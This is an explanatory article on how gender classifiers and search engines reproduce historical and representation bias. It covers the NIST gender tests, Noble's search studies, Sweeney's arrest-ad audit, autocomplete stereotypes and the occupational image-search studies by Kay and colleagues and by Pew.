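# How automated systems reproduce past discrimination: audits of gender classification and search engines

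## How a system can repeat past discrimination without being told to

Automated systems that learn from existing records or rank existing material can reproduce the discrimination in that material, even if nobody has written a discriminatory rule into the software. Researchers have studied this effect closely in gender classification software and search engines. In the Gender Shades audit of 2017 and 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that labels a photographed face as male or female. The scholar Safiya Noble began collecting search results for phrases such as "black girls" in 2009. Auditors can count errors in gender classification because each label is right or wrong, but there is no correct page of search results to compare against, so anyone who calls a page biased has to say what it should have looked like.

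### Historical bias and representation bias

Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* that "the data is biased", a common explanation for such results, lumps together problems with different origins and remedies. They list seven sources of harm, two of which recur throughout the work on faces and search. Historical bias is present when discrimination shaped the world that the data record, even if the data record it accurately. Representation bias arises when developers build or test a system on data that include few people from some groups, so that the system works less well for those groups.

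Suppose a region's schools and firms kept women out of engineering for decades, so that only 500 of its 10,000 engineers are women. A representative sample of 200 engineers would have 190 men and 10 women, the same 5 per cent share of women as in the workforce. A hiring model that learns from this sample may still treat being a man as a mark of a good engineer, because the sample accurately reflects the effects of past discrimination.

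In a neighbouring region, women hold 3,000 of the 10,000 posts. A researcher there takes 200 names from an old professional directory that few women ever joined, and also ends up with 190 men and 10 women. An accurate sample would have included 60 women, and this kind of shortfall is called representation bias. The two files have the same make-up, so the counts alone don't show which region excluded women and which had a directory that listed too few of them.

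The remedies differ, though. Where women hold 3,000 posts, better sampling raises their share of the data from 5 to 30 per cent. Where they hold 500, a sample ten times as large contains 1,900 men and 100 women, which is still 5 per cent. The extra records can still help, because a model with 100 examples of women may judge individual women more reliably than a model with 10. Suresh and Guttag make this point with pregnant people, who might form 5 per cent of a population aged 18 to 40, so even a perfect sample would give the model little data about them. One data set can therefore have both biases at once.

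Suresh and Guttag also describe two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and it improves when she adds records of women who had heart attacks. Her co-worker trains a model on résumés and human ratings to pick laboratory technicians, and finds that it scores women low. He adds more women's résumés, but the model does not improve, because the same kind of rater scored the new résumés. Suresh and Guttag class a rating that poorly reflects ability as measurement bias, but they conclude that collecting more data in the same way will probably not help with historical bias either.

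Deliberate over-sampling or under-sampling may help, so that the data no longer mirror the world. Someone must then decide what the data should show, which statistics cannot settle. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the framework, Suresh and Guttag (2019) ask whether image search results for "CEO" should match the proportion of women among Fortune 500 chief executives, which was 5 per cent in 2018. They answer that the people with a stake in the result, including those it might harm, have to judge, and that their judgement may go against accurate data.

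Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had divided the subject differently in 1996, by the point at which bias enters a computer system. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, summarise their three categories:

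- Pre-existing bias comes from individuals or from society, and is there before anyone builds the system.
- Technical bias comes from technical constraints. A results page with room for ten links, for instance, hides whatever the ranking puts eleventh.
- Emergent bias appears in use, when a system does not suit the abilities or values of the people who use it. Software whose designers assumed that every user reads English well would acquire such a bias in a country where many do not.

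Suresh and Guttag note that pre-existing bias corresponds to what they call historical bias when it refers to social stereotypes that appear in a data set. The older scheme, which includes pre-existing bias, has the advantage of also covering systems that do not learn from data. It also called for freedom from bias to be one of the criteria for judging a system's quality, a demand that engineers and their critics still disagree about.

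### What counts as harm

The usual terms for these harms come from work that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues presented in 2017. In a lecture that year, which Gizmodo reported, Crawford said that an allocative harm occurs when "a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Examples include a bank's model that wrongly rejects a loan applicant and any system that deprives a person of a job or their liberty. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group in its output.

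Suresh and Guttag's example of representational harm is a search engine that disproportionately shows advertisements about criminal records when someone searches for an African American name. The advertisement presents a stereotype to whoever ran the search, even if no lender ever sees it. If a lender does see it and refuses a loan because of it, the harm is also allocative. Allocative harm gets more attention, partly because it is easier to measure. Most mathematical definitions of fairness address only allocative harm because they concern decisions about people.

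Unequal error rates don't fit neatly into either category. Bender's lecture slides on the social impact of language technology list "quality of service" as a further type, using the example of speech recognition that works better for some groups than for others. A face classifier that mislabels one group more often also belongs there. The consequences of a mistake depend on what the classifier is used for. It may lead an advertising screen to show the wrong advertisement, or prevent a woman from entering a women-only space.

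### From a photograph to a label

To build a gender classifier, developers gather photographs of faces and label each one "male" or "female". Under a split that Suresh and Guttag use as an illustration, 600 of 1,000 images would go to training, 100 to comparing versions of the model, and 300 to a final test. In training, a program passes each image through a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, compares the output with the label, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the average error. Nobody specifies which features of a face to use. Because the program reduces the average error over all the training images, a group that appears in few of them has little effect on the result.

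The final test can fail to reveal the problem for the same reason. A classifier might misclassify 30 per cent of the faces in one group and 1 per cent of all others. If that group makes up 5 per cent of the test images, the overall error is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1, or about 2.5 per cent, and the developer can truthfully advertise an accuracy above 97 per cent.

What the finished model produces is usually a number, and somebody has to turn it into a word. In a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, the software returned a score between 0, for certainty that the face was male, and 1, for certainty that it was female. Ngan and Grother (2015), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, define the two possible errors in terms of a threshold T, the score from which a face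 counts as female:

- false male rate at T = women who score below T ÷ all women
- false female rate at T = men who score T or higher ÷ all men

Moving the threshold T reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With T at 0.5, a woman who scores 0.48 is labelled "male". Lowering T to 0.45 corrects her label but also labels every man who scores between 0.45 and 0.5 "female". In Ngan and Grother's example of a women-only entrance, a setting strict enough to be right 99 per cent of the time that the person is a woman would wrongly reject 10 per cent of women.

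A single threshold can also treat groups unequally when their scores are distributed differently. Every algorithm in the NIST test became less accurate for women as age increased. The most accurate one labelled 97.3 per cent of women aged 21 to 30 correctly, but only 82.5 per cent of those aged 81 to 90. Ngan and Grother suggested lowering the threshold for people the software estimates to be old. This simple technical fix cannot reduce the error rate for older men and may raise it.

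Gender classification is one of several tasks that people loosely call facial recognition. Before it comes face detection, in which software finds whether and where a picture contains a face. Face matching, by contrast, concerns identity. When NIST announced a study of matching software in December 2019, it distinguished one-to-one matching, which checks a photograph against another of the same person, as when a phone unlocks, from one-to-many matching, which searches a whole database for a person. Matching software makes a false positive when it treats two people as the same person, and a false negative when it fails to match two pictures of one person. A false negative at a phone's lock screen means the owner has to try again, whereas a false positive in a database search can put the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

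These errors differ from misclassifying a woman as a man, and a high error rate on one task does not establish a high error rate on another. Press coverage has generally ignored this distinction, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023). NIST has since split its testing programme into one part for identity checks and another for image analysis.

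### From a web page to a search result

In a guide for website owners updated in August 2025, Google divides its search engine's work into three stages. Past human behaviour affects each stage.

1. Crawling. Automated programs download pages, and they find many new ones by following links from pages that they have already visited. What they can find depends on what people have published and linked to.
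2. Indexing. The engine analyses the text, images and videos on each page and stores the information in a very large database. For a picture this includes the alt attribute, a short description that the site's owner writes. A photograph of a woman in a laboratory therefore enters the index with the words that somebody chose for her, "chemist" or "assistant".
3. Serving. When a user types a query, the engine looks for matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device.

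Google uses records of what earlier users did "[a]t every stage of the search process", from crawling to ranking, according to a ruling in the US government's antitrust case against the company, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. The article cautions that the statements in the court documents came from people outside Google and may not describe the search engine as it runs today.

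Search engines also show suggested queries and advertisements. As a user types, the engine suggests ways to complete the query, drawing on what other people have searched for. Kay and colleagues cite earlier work in which the suggestions for sexual and racial minorities included more negatively framed questions. Google does not accept payment for a higher place in the ordinary results, but advertisers do pay to appear beside them. A search company has reason to favour the advertisements that users are likely to click. If people have clicked more often on advertisements containing the word "arrest" beside one kind of name than beside another, that wording can come to dominate for those names, even if no advertiser intended it.

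Kay and colleagues point out that a search engine can return biased results even if neither its designers nor its ranking method favours any group, because an index that faithfully represents biased source material will yield results with the same biases. If nine in ten of the web's photographs of an occupation show men, a page of twenty pictures that reflects the web accurately will have eighteen of men. This is historical bias, as in the first engineering example, and crawling more of the same web would not remove it. Ranking can then make the bias worse, because people take a high position as a sign of quality and click on results already near the top, and those clicks become data for the next ranking.

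### What a test from outside can establish

Companies seldom let outsiders inspect their code or training data, so most of the evidence comes from black-box audits, in which a researcher feeds inputs to a system and studies the outputs. In the 2015 NIST test, for example, Ngan and Grother took finished software from five companies and a university and ran it on 951,766 visa and police photographs without retraining it. All nine algorithms were less accurate for women than for men, by between 1.8 and 12.5 percentage points.

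An accuracy figure applies to the images and software versions tested, and it depends on what the testers count. Ngan and Grother left out photographs for which a program gave no answer. This made little difference for most algorithms, but one gave no answer for about 15 per cent of the images, so its accuracy figure describes only the rest.

Most of the algorithms did worst on people from Taiwan and Japan, where they more often mistook men for women. Ngan and Grother considered whether slimmer faces, rarer facial hair and the popularity of longer hairstyles among men might explain this, but warned that their results "do not determine cause". Too few East Asian faces in the training data would produce the same pattern, and a badly placed threshold might too. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs either the training data or an experiment that changes one thing at a time, such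 as giving the same face different hair. NIST's 2019 study of face matching included the same warning, although it tested 189 algorithms on over 18 million images, which suggests that a larger study does not solve the problem.

Skewed results have more possible causes in a search engine. If an auditor searches for "engineer" and sees mostly men, the web may have few pictures of women engineers, the owners of such pictures may have described them in other words, or earlier users' clicks may have influenced the results. Results can also vary by city and device. The auditor can use employment statistics to check whether women make up a smaller share of the results than of the occupation. Finding the stage at which women were left out would require examining the index and the ranking system, which outsiders can rarely do.

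## Searches for Black girls and Black names, 2009 to 2018

Employment statistics don't help in judging a search about a group of people, so early researchers either read a few result pages closely or collected and counted hundreds or thousands of results.

### What Noble found

Noble (2018) writes in *Algorithms of Oppression* that she first searched Google for "black girls" in 2009, at the suggestion of her friend André Brock, a fellow academic. In spring 2011, by then a doctoral student, she was looking for activities for her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins and again got a page full of pornography. She had expected her Black feminist reading on the same laptop to influence the results, but it had not.

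The results page she documented most fully dates from 18 September 2011. By her count, half of the first ten results were pornographic or sexualised, though the query contained neither "porn" nor "sex". Three were blogs about Black women's social or cultural life, and one concerned a British band of white men called Black Girls. According to an excerpt from the book in Time, a crude word for female genitals appeared on the page four times, "sugary" twice, and "teen", "hot" and "porn star" once each. The advertisements beside the results were also sexual, and Google did not block explicit material from its advertising programme until 2014.

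*What Search Engines Say About Women* (Noble, 2012), an article in the feminist magazine Bitch, describes how Noble's students repeated the search in class. They assumed that they had made a mistake, so they added quotation marks and checked that nobody was logged in to Gmail. From year to year, one pornographic site replaced another as the top result. In one term, however, Black Girls Rock!, a charity for young women of colour, ranked high on the first page while it was promoting a television special, which is publicity that few organisations can afford. Noble also warned that location, browsing history and filters would change the results a reader saw.

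She kept collecting pages until 2016. In 2013 she found that results for Asian, Latina and white girls also presented them as sexual objects, merchandise or curiosities. Her image searches included "beautiful", "ugly" and "professor style". The last was similar to the occupation searches that other researchers were studying with counts. In June 2016 Kabir Ali, a teenager in Virginia, posted a video of his image searches. "Three black teenagers" returned police mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned cheerful, wholesome pictures.

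### Noble's account of the causes

Noble's book begins its argument with Google's income from advertisers, who choose keywords, set a daily budget and pay when somebody clicks. She quotes a paper that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote as graduate students, which predicted that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over consumers. She concludes that Google makes "advertising algorithms, not information algorithms", and that advertising influences even the results that aren't labelled as advertising. Google denies that anyone can pay for a higher place in those results. Her searches can't show who is right, because a popular pornographic site might rank high with or without such an influence. A more modest claim, which doesn't depend on hidden payments, is that a company that earns money from clicks has little reason to demote pages that attract them.

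Brin and Page's ranking method, PageRank, treats a link to a page as a vote for it, much as scholars treat citations as a sign of a work's importance. Noble objects that scholarly work usually passes peer review before anyone cites it, whereas nobody has to check a web page before linking to it. Ranking by popularity also favours the larger group. Suppose that 1,000 people search for "black girls" in a day, 900 of them men looking for pornography and 100 of them girls looking for something about themselves. A ranking that follows clicks will suit the 900, even if all 100 girls click on something else. Noble told Howard (2018), in *The Surprising Reason Why All Google Searches Aren't Created Equal*, that men's searches for pornography largely determine what people find about girls and women.

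She doesn't think popularity alone explains the results, since nobody had typed "porn". She also points to search engine optimisation, which means rewriting a site's code and text and arranging links to it so that it ranks higher in searches for chosen words. In 2005, a search for "miserable failure" led to a page about President George W. Bush because pranksters had used these methods. Pornography companies have the money and skill to compete for the words "black girls", but the girls themselves don't. The result pages fit this explanation, but they don't show which links or edits raised a particular site's ranking.

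In Pew Research Center surveys cited by Noble, 73 per cent of search engine users said in 2012 that most or all of what they found was accurate and trustworthy. Pew also found that 62 per cent did not know the difference between paid and unpaid results. If people take a high rank as a sign of truth, pornography at the top of the page lends credibility to a stereotype, dating back to American slavery, that Black women are sexually available.

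This is why she criticised an advertising campaign for the United Nations in October 2013. The advertisements printed Google's suggested searches, such as "women should stay at home", over the mouths of women of colour to show how sexist public opinion still was. Noble argued that the campaign blamed the people who search and ignored the company that ranks and displays the results. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, the web's pages about Black girls have a historical bias. Noble adds that Google's business gives it a motive not to correct that bias.

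### The change of 2012

Google's results for "black girls" changed in 2012, although Noble's accounts differ on the month. In an update dated 15 April 2012, which a reader copied into an annotation on one digital copy of her Bitch article, she apparently thanks Google for a recent change that ended pornography's dominance. In the excerpt in Time, she puts the change about five months after the article, which came out that spring, and in the book's introduction she gives August. The results may have changed more than once. The improvement was at best partial, because at the end of 2012 she recorded a new first result, a site whose name described Black girls as "easy".

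According to a description of Noble's 2018 book, a search for Black girls is likely to bring up sexually explicit terms. In the book itself, Noble writes that the search no longer yields nearly as many pornographic results as it did in 2011. A harmless results page in 2018 would have contradicted the description, but not her record of what Google showed in 2011.

The cause of the change is unclear. In the introduction she mentions Panda, an update to Google's ranking system, but does not claim to know what part it played, and she writes in Time that she cannot say whether her article had any influence. An outside observer could not tell whether the results changed because of a new ranking rule, a manual correction, or a shift in what the pornography sites were doing.

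Noble does not consider the change a solution, partly because it affected only one phrase. In August 2012, searches for Latina and Asian girls still led to sexualised pages. When Ali's video spread in 2016, Google called the results an anomaly beyond its control, and soon afterwards one of his followers found a picture of a white "criminal" among the results for "three white teens". Noble thought Google had deliberately adjusted the results, though the heavy news coverage could also have altered them. In her view, the company repeatedly denies responsibility and then adjusts whatever has caused embarrassment.

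Noble's other example is the search term "Jew", which returned antisemitic sites. Google said that it could not remove them and advised people to search for "Jewish people" instead. Yet it filtered out such pages in France and Germany, where the law bans neo-Nazi material. Noble infers that the company can intervene and chooses when to do so. The comparison has limits, since removing material that a law defines is easier than deciding what a search for "black girls" should return. But a technical fix for one query doesn't change the system's secrecy or its reliance on advertising income and the majority's clicks. Noble therefore wants regulation and, in *Algorithms of Oppression*, a video on Amara, calls for public-interest search engines free of commercial bias. This puts her among the strongest critics in the wider dispute over technical fixes.

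### Sweeney's test of 2,184 names

Latanya Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) began with a search for her own name. An advertisement beside the results suggested that Sweeney, a Harvard professor, had an arrest record, but she could find none. Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records about individuals, had placed the advertisement. Searches for three women called Kristen brought up none of the company's advertisements, although its database listed arrests for two of them.

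To test whether this was a pattern, she needed first names that signal race. She took 32 from a hiring experiment in which employers offered 50 per cent more interviews to applicants with white-identifying names than to equally qualified applicants with Black-identifying ones. She took another 32 from a study of Californian birth records and added Latanya and Latisha. Three names were on both lists, so she had 63 in total.

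Advertisers had bid on exact combinations of first name and surname, so she also needed the full names of real people. She searched for each first name together with a degree such as PhD or MD, and looked it up on PeekYou, a directory of people active online. This gave her 2,184 full names, 835 with Black-identifying first names and 1,349 with white-identifying ones. She checked the names against photographs where she could find them. Of the people pictured, 88 per cent of those with Black-identifying names appeared to be Black, and 96 per cent of those with white-identifying names appeared to be white.

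Sweeney searched for every full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried advertisements supplied by Google, between 24 September and 23 October 2012. She cleared the browser's stored data before each search and varied the time, browser and location. The searches produced 5,337 advertisements, 4,473 on Reuters.com and 864 on Google.com. Instant Checkmate placed 1,557 of them, more than any other company, and its main competitors never used the word "arrest". On Google.com, she also counted wording about a "criminal" history as suggesting an arrest.

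| Site | First names | Instant Checkmate advertisements | Suggesting an arrest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| Reuters.com | white-identifying | 638 | 308 | 48% |
| Google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 | 92% |
| Google.com | white-identifying | 66 | 53 | 80% |

She applied a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with those to expect if the wording had nothing to do with the name. On Reuters.com, 599 of the 1,126 advertisements mentioned an arrest, or 53 per cent. (She gives 544 at one point, but the two groups add up to 599.) At that rate the 488 advertisements for Black-identifying names should have included about 260 that mentioned an arrest, and there were 291. The test makes the same comparison for all four combinations of name and wording and adds up the results:

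χ² = sum of (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count = 14.32

Chance alone would produce a value that large less than 0.1% of the time. For Google.com the value was 7.71, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

The most quotable figures exaggerate the difference between the groups. On Reuters.com, 86 per cent of the advertisements for people called DeShawn mentioned an arrest, against 23 per cent for people called Jill, but the groups as a whole were only about 11 percentage points apart. Some names went against the pattern, with 81 per cent for Dustin, a white-identifying name, and 25 per cent for Imani, a Black-identifying one. The test also treats every advertisement as independent, but those for the same first name tended to be alike, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than "once in 1,000" implies. The gap was 63 against 47 per cent among the professionals, and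 57 against 51 per cent among the names from PeekYou. Sweeney reports no separate test for the PeekYou names, but her formula gives a value of about 2.2, which chance would produce roughly one time in seven.

On Google.com, by contrast, the test misses most of the difference because it compares only the wording of the advertisements that appeared, not how often they appeared. Instant Checkmate's advertisements appeared about 44 times for every 100 Black-identifying names and 5 times for every 100 white-identifying ones.

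If an employer sees such an advertisement and rejects the applicant, the harm is allocative as well as representational. Sweeney compared her figures with a rule of thumb in American employment law, under which a practice may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of another's. On Reuters.com, Black-identifying names received neutral wording 77 per cent as often as white-identifying names. She did not study any employer's decisions, and the rule does not apply to advertisements.

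### Advertiser, algorithm or searchers

Sweeney leaves open whether Instant Checkmate, Google or society was at fault. The advertiser could have written different texts for different first names, or bid on more names of one kind. Instant Checkmate denied writing different texts for different first names, saying it had given Google the same texts for groups of surnames. Google described its process as race-neutral and said advertisers' decisions drove the outcome, according to *Online search ads expose racial bias, study finds* (AFP, 2013), which also notes that a Google grant had paid for part of the research.

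Both companies could have been telling the truth. Suppose that Instant Checkmate supplied two texts for every name, one asking "Arrested?" and one neutral, and that Google's software began by showing them equally often. Suppose also that 3 in 100 viewers clicked the arrest text and 2 in 100 the neutral one when the name was Black-identifying, and that these rates were reversed for white-identifying names. If the software gradually showed the text with more clicks more often, it would end up showing different wording for the two groups of names without any information about race. Searchers' prejudice would then have caused the difference, and the software would have enlarged it.

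Some of the data fit this account. Sixty-two full names appeared twice in the sample, and 37 of them produced a different advertisement the second time on Reuters.com. Google was therefore varying the advertisements for a single name, as it would if it were testing them. The shortage of advertisements for white-identifying names on Google.com points more towards the bidding, but Google could also decline to show an advertisement if the bid was too low. To separate the causes, Sweeney would have needed Instant Checkmate's list of texts and bids and Google's record of clicks, which a black-box audit does not provide.

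### The questions Google suggested

Autocomplete suggestions show more directly what people search for. In *Why do white people have thin lips*, Baker and Potts (2013) typed a question word and a social group into Google, such as "why are blacks", and recorded the suggested questions. They collected 2,690 questions about 12 groups and sorted them by the quality each mentioned. Questions about Muslims and Jewish people often concerned appearance or behaviour, and questions about white people concerned sexual attitudes.

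Men, Black people and gay people attracted the most negative stereotypes, Baker reported in *In the press*, on the website of CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University. The inclusion of men fits poorly with any theory that hostile suggestions simply follow a group's lack of power.

HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds* quotes Baker and Potts saying that such questions appear because many people have typed them before. Users then probably click on the suggestions, which keeps them on the list. This explanation traces the prejudice to searchers, an emphasis that Noble disliked in the United Nations campaign. The two views are compatible, since users may supply the questions while Google decides whether to display them. Baker and Potts inferred the mechanism from the suggestions, without access to Google's records.

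They thought that younger or uncritical users might absorb the stereotypes and that prejudiced users might feel vindicated, but they did not claim that readers absorb them automatically. They proposed that users be able to flag a suggestion as offensive, and that Google hide it after a certain number of complaints. Such a threshold would serve a small minority badly, because it has fewer members to complain. A German court went further in May 2013. According to Potts in CASS's *Beyond 'auto-complete search forms'*, it said that Google must ensure that its suggestions are not offensive or defamatory.

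### What a few chosen searches can prove

Noble says she relies on "only a handful of illustrative searches". She prefers close reading because it includes the history behind a result, which a count leaves out. But she chose searches whose results had struck her or other people as offensive, and someone else could choose a handful that returned harmless pages. Neither set would show how often Google returns sexualised results for searches about women, or whether it treated Black girls worse than white girls, whose results she also criticised. Answering those questions would require fixing a list of queries in advance and applying the same count to each group.

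Noble's defenders can reply that a page of search results can be objectionable without a representative sample of other searches. A Black girl who searches for "black girls" and finds pornography has suffered a representational harm, however well Google answers other queries. In 2012, 83 per cent of search engine users used Google. If millions of people saw the page, the harm was serious in its own right, but Noble does not say how many people searched for the phrase, so the scale is a guess. The reply is sound about the page itself, but it gives less support to her explanation of how the page arose, or to her larger claim that such oppression is fundamental to the way the web works.

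Sweeney's sample more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that one company's advertisements on two websites differed by type of name during one month. Baker and Potts covered more groups, but their totals depend on which question words they chose and what they judged to be negative.

Researchers have since run similar tests on other services. *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* (2024) studied YouTube because most earlier work had concentrated on Google's main search engine. More than a decade after the Lancaster study, it reported that suggestions for queries about racial groups still included insulting stereotypes.

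## Image search and the gender of occupations, 2013 to 2021

Image search results for occupations can be compared with official workforce statistics, a benchmark that Noble's searches lacked. Whether the pictures ought to match the workforce is a separate question. Kay and colleagues compared the pictures with the statistics in the first of four linked studies, then tested how people respond to the pictures.

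### Women in the job and women in the pictures

Kay and colleagues started from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of occupations. They left out titles that cover several jobs, such as "musicians, singers, and related workers", and jobs with gendered names, such as "seamstress". Between 26 and 29 July 2013, they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of the remaining 96 occupations. Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each image.

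The researchers then dropped more than half of the occupations. "Dishwasher" mostly returned machines, "baker" returned people named Baker, and "hairdresser" returned too many pictures that included the client. For "firefighter", a majority of labellers agreed on only 64 per cent of the images, largely because many showed dark silhouettes, which some labellers marked as male anyway. The gender distribution across the 45 remaining occupations did not differ significantly from that across the bureau's full list of 535.

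Some of the gaps were large. Women made up 11 per cent of the people shown for "CEO" but 27 per cent of American chief executives, according to a news release from the University of Washington. They made up 25 per cent of the people shown for "author" but 56 per cent of actual authors. Women were overrepresented in the pictures of telemarketers, at 64 per cent compared with 50 per cent in the job. But for nearly half of the occupations, including engineer and pharmacist, the two shares differed by no more than five percentage points, and Kay said he was surprised at how good the results were.

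The researchers looked for two patterns across all 45 occupations. One was a general shortage of women. The other was stereotype exaggeration, in which search results show an occupation's majority gender even more often than its real share of the workforce. To test for exaggeration they fitted two curves, both of which use log-odds, the logarithm of the number of women per man:

- without exaggeration: log-odds of women in the pictures = a + b × log-odds of women in the job
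- with exaggeration: log-odds of women in the pictures = a + b × share of women in the job

The curve with exaggeration is S-shaped, so women's share of the images can move away from 50% faster than their share of the workforce does. This curve fitted the data better, but comparing the two curves gave p = 0.06. If both were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about 6 times in 100, just above the usual limit of 5. Kay and colleagues therefore report "some evidence" for exaggeration.

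The evidence for a general shortage of women was stronger. In an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, the odds that a picture showed a woman were 0.77 to 1. Kay and colleagues give this as about 45 per cent women, although 0.77 ÷ 1.77 is about 43.5 per cent. Their margin of error runs from 38.9 to 48.2 per cent, which excludes an even split.

In jobs held mostly by men, the overall shortage of women in the results and the exaggeration of each job's gender imbalance both reduce the number of women shown. In jobs held mostly by women, the two effects roughly cancel out. The results for "author" fit only the shortage, since women were the majority of authors but a minority in the pictures. Like other black-box audits, the study could not show where the imbalance arose.

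### Which pictures people prefer

Image search results can include the right number of women for an occupation and still demean them. While sorting the images, Kay and colleagues noticed that many "female construction workers" were models in skimpy costumes. For their second study, they took up to eight pictures of men and eight of women from each occupation and asked Mechanical Turk workers how well eight adjectives, including "professional", "competent", "sexy" and "inappropriate", described the person shown.

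Raters found pictures of a gender more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less provocative or inappropriate, when that gender held a larger share of the occupation. The study could not separate two possible explanations. The pictures of the minority gender may really have been worse, as with the construction workers, or the raters may have marked people down for doing an unexpected job.

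In the third study, participants saw a page of eight pictures and chose one to illustrate the occupation in an imaginary business presentation. The researchers had made these pages by re-ranking, which means reordering search results after retrieval to meet a target, such as a given share of women. Some pages showed only men, some showed only women, and some showed equal numbers of each. Others matched the gender proportions in Google's results or in the workforce, or reversed those proportions.

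Participants more often chose a picture that matched the occupation's majority gender, even after the researchers controlled for the adjective ratings. By their model, the odds that a woman would choose a given picture of a man were about 1.7 times as high in an occupation with 80 per cent men as in one with 20 per cent. Men and women chose similarly, and neither group generally preferred pictures of one gender. Participants also rated pages higher for quality when they showed more people of the occupation's majority gender. A search company that adjusts its ranking to please users could therefore strengthen a stereotype without intending to.

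### How far a page moves an estimate

The fourth study asked whether the pictures change what people believe. Participants first estimated the percentage of women in an occupation, with questions about education, growth and prestige alongside to disguise the purpose. Their estimates were good, and the real shares accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in them. Two weeks later the same people looked at a page with an altered gender balance and answered again. Kay and colleagues then calculated which combination of the earlier estimate and the page best predicted the new answer:

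later estimate = 0.074 + 0.070 × share of women shown + 0.803 × earlier estimate

Suppose someone first guessed 30 per cent. After they see a page with two women among eight pictures, the formula predicts a new estimate of 0.074 + 0.070 × 0.25 + 0.803 × 0.30, or 33.2 per cent. With six women among the eight, it predicts 36.7 per cent. Tripling the number of women raises the estimate by 3.5 percentage points, and changing the page from all men to all women raises it by seven.

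The 7 per cent in the study's best-known finding is this weight of 0.070. Kay and colleagues describe it in one place as a shift in estimates of about 7 per cent, and *Representativeness and face-ism* (Ulloa, Richter and colleagues, 2022) repeats that wording, which readers could easily mistake for seven percentage points. The weight has a standard error of 0.024, so its plausible range is about 2 to 12 per cent.

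The formula can compare one page with another, but it is a poor measure of how far a page moved anyone from an earlier belief. It predicts that the person who guessed 30 per cent will say 31.5 even after seeing a page of eight men. People who give a low figure the first time tend to give a higher one the second time whatever pictures they see, and the study would have needed a group that saw none to measure that drift.

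Participants answered immediately after seeing the page, so the study shows a short-term effect. Kay and colleagues suggest that the effect might accumulate with repeated exposure, citing cultivation theory, the idea that television's portrayal of the world gradually shapes viewers' beliefs about it. They did not test this. They also measured only participants' estimates, whereas later experiments examined hiring choices as well.

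### A larger count in 2018

The Pew Research Center repeated the comparison with more occupations and used software to label the images. Lam, Wojcik and colleagues (2018), in *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, searched Google for 239 job titles between July and September 2018. They kept the 105 titles that returned enough pictures and for which most of the pictures showed people who did the job. Because commercial gender classification had proved less accurate for some racial groups, they trained their own classifier on 26,981 faces from varied sources. It correctly classified 95 per cent of the faces held back from training and 88 per cent of a sample of the search results.

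Men made up 60 per cent of the people in the pictures and 54 per cent of the workers in these jobs. The comparison is rough because jobs with more workers count for more in the workforce figure, while each job supplied at most 100 pictures. Compared with their share of the workforce, women were underrepresented in the pictures for 57 per cent of occupations and overrepresented for 42 per cent, with an exact match for pharmacists. In the ten occupations where women were most underrepresented, the gap averaged 33 percentage points. Women made up 10 per cent of the chief executives in the pictures and 28 per cent of those in the workforce, figures that had hardly changed since 2013. On average, the first woman appeared at position 3.7 in the search results and the first man at position 2.0.

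Pew's results, however, suggest that image search understates gender imbalances in jobs rather than exaggerating stereotypes. One gender made up at least 80 per cent of workers in 38 per cent of the jobs, but at least 80 per cent of the people pictured in only 21 per cent. Women were 2 per cent of plumbers but 9 per cent of the people in pictures of plumbers, and 6 per cent of truck drivers but 15 per cent of those pictured. Valley News reported that searches for some jobs held mostly by women, such as bartender and probation officer, returned mostly pictures of men.

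Some of this disagreement may come from the classifier. Suppose it mislabelled 12 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women, and nobody corrected for this. A set of pictures with no women would then appear to be 12 per cent women, a higher share than Pew measured for plumbers. A set that was 85 per cent men would appear to be about 77 per cent men, and the job would no longer count as dominated by one gender. Such errors make very unequal pages look more mixed than they are. They would make the shortage of female chief executives look smaller, so they cannot explain it.

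The two sets of results may also be partly compatible. An S-shaped curve like the one Kay and colleagues fitted flattens out before it reaches zero, so it can predict a few women in the image results for a job that has almost none, and still predict too few for a job that is a quarter female. Google's results may also have changed in the five years between the searches. The average shortage of women is well supported so far, while stereotype exaggeration is plausible but was not confirmed by the larger study.

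Both studies discarded over half of their candidate occupations, mainly because the pictures showed clients, objects or several people at once. Their results therefore describe jobs that are easy to illustrate with a picture of one worker. *Perceptions in Pixels*, a later study of image search, criticizes this research more broadly for relying mainly on queries chosen by hand, such as occupations. The same criticism applies to Noble's searches.

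### Three targets for a results page

A search company that wanted to correct its image results would have to choose a target. Kay and colleagues set out three options without choosing among them: accept or even increase the exaggeration, match the workforce, or show equal numbers of men and women. The table below uses the 2013 figures to show the results of each option for "CEO", a query that researchers later retested. The last column applies the formula from the fourth study to someone whose first guess was the correct 27 per cent. It assumes that a page of 100 pictures has the same effect as a page of eight.

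| Target | Women in 100 pictures | Predicted later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept Google's results | 11 | 29.9% |
| Match the workforce | 27 | 31.0% |
| Show equal numbers | 50 | 32.6% |

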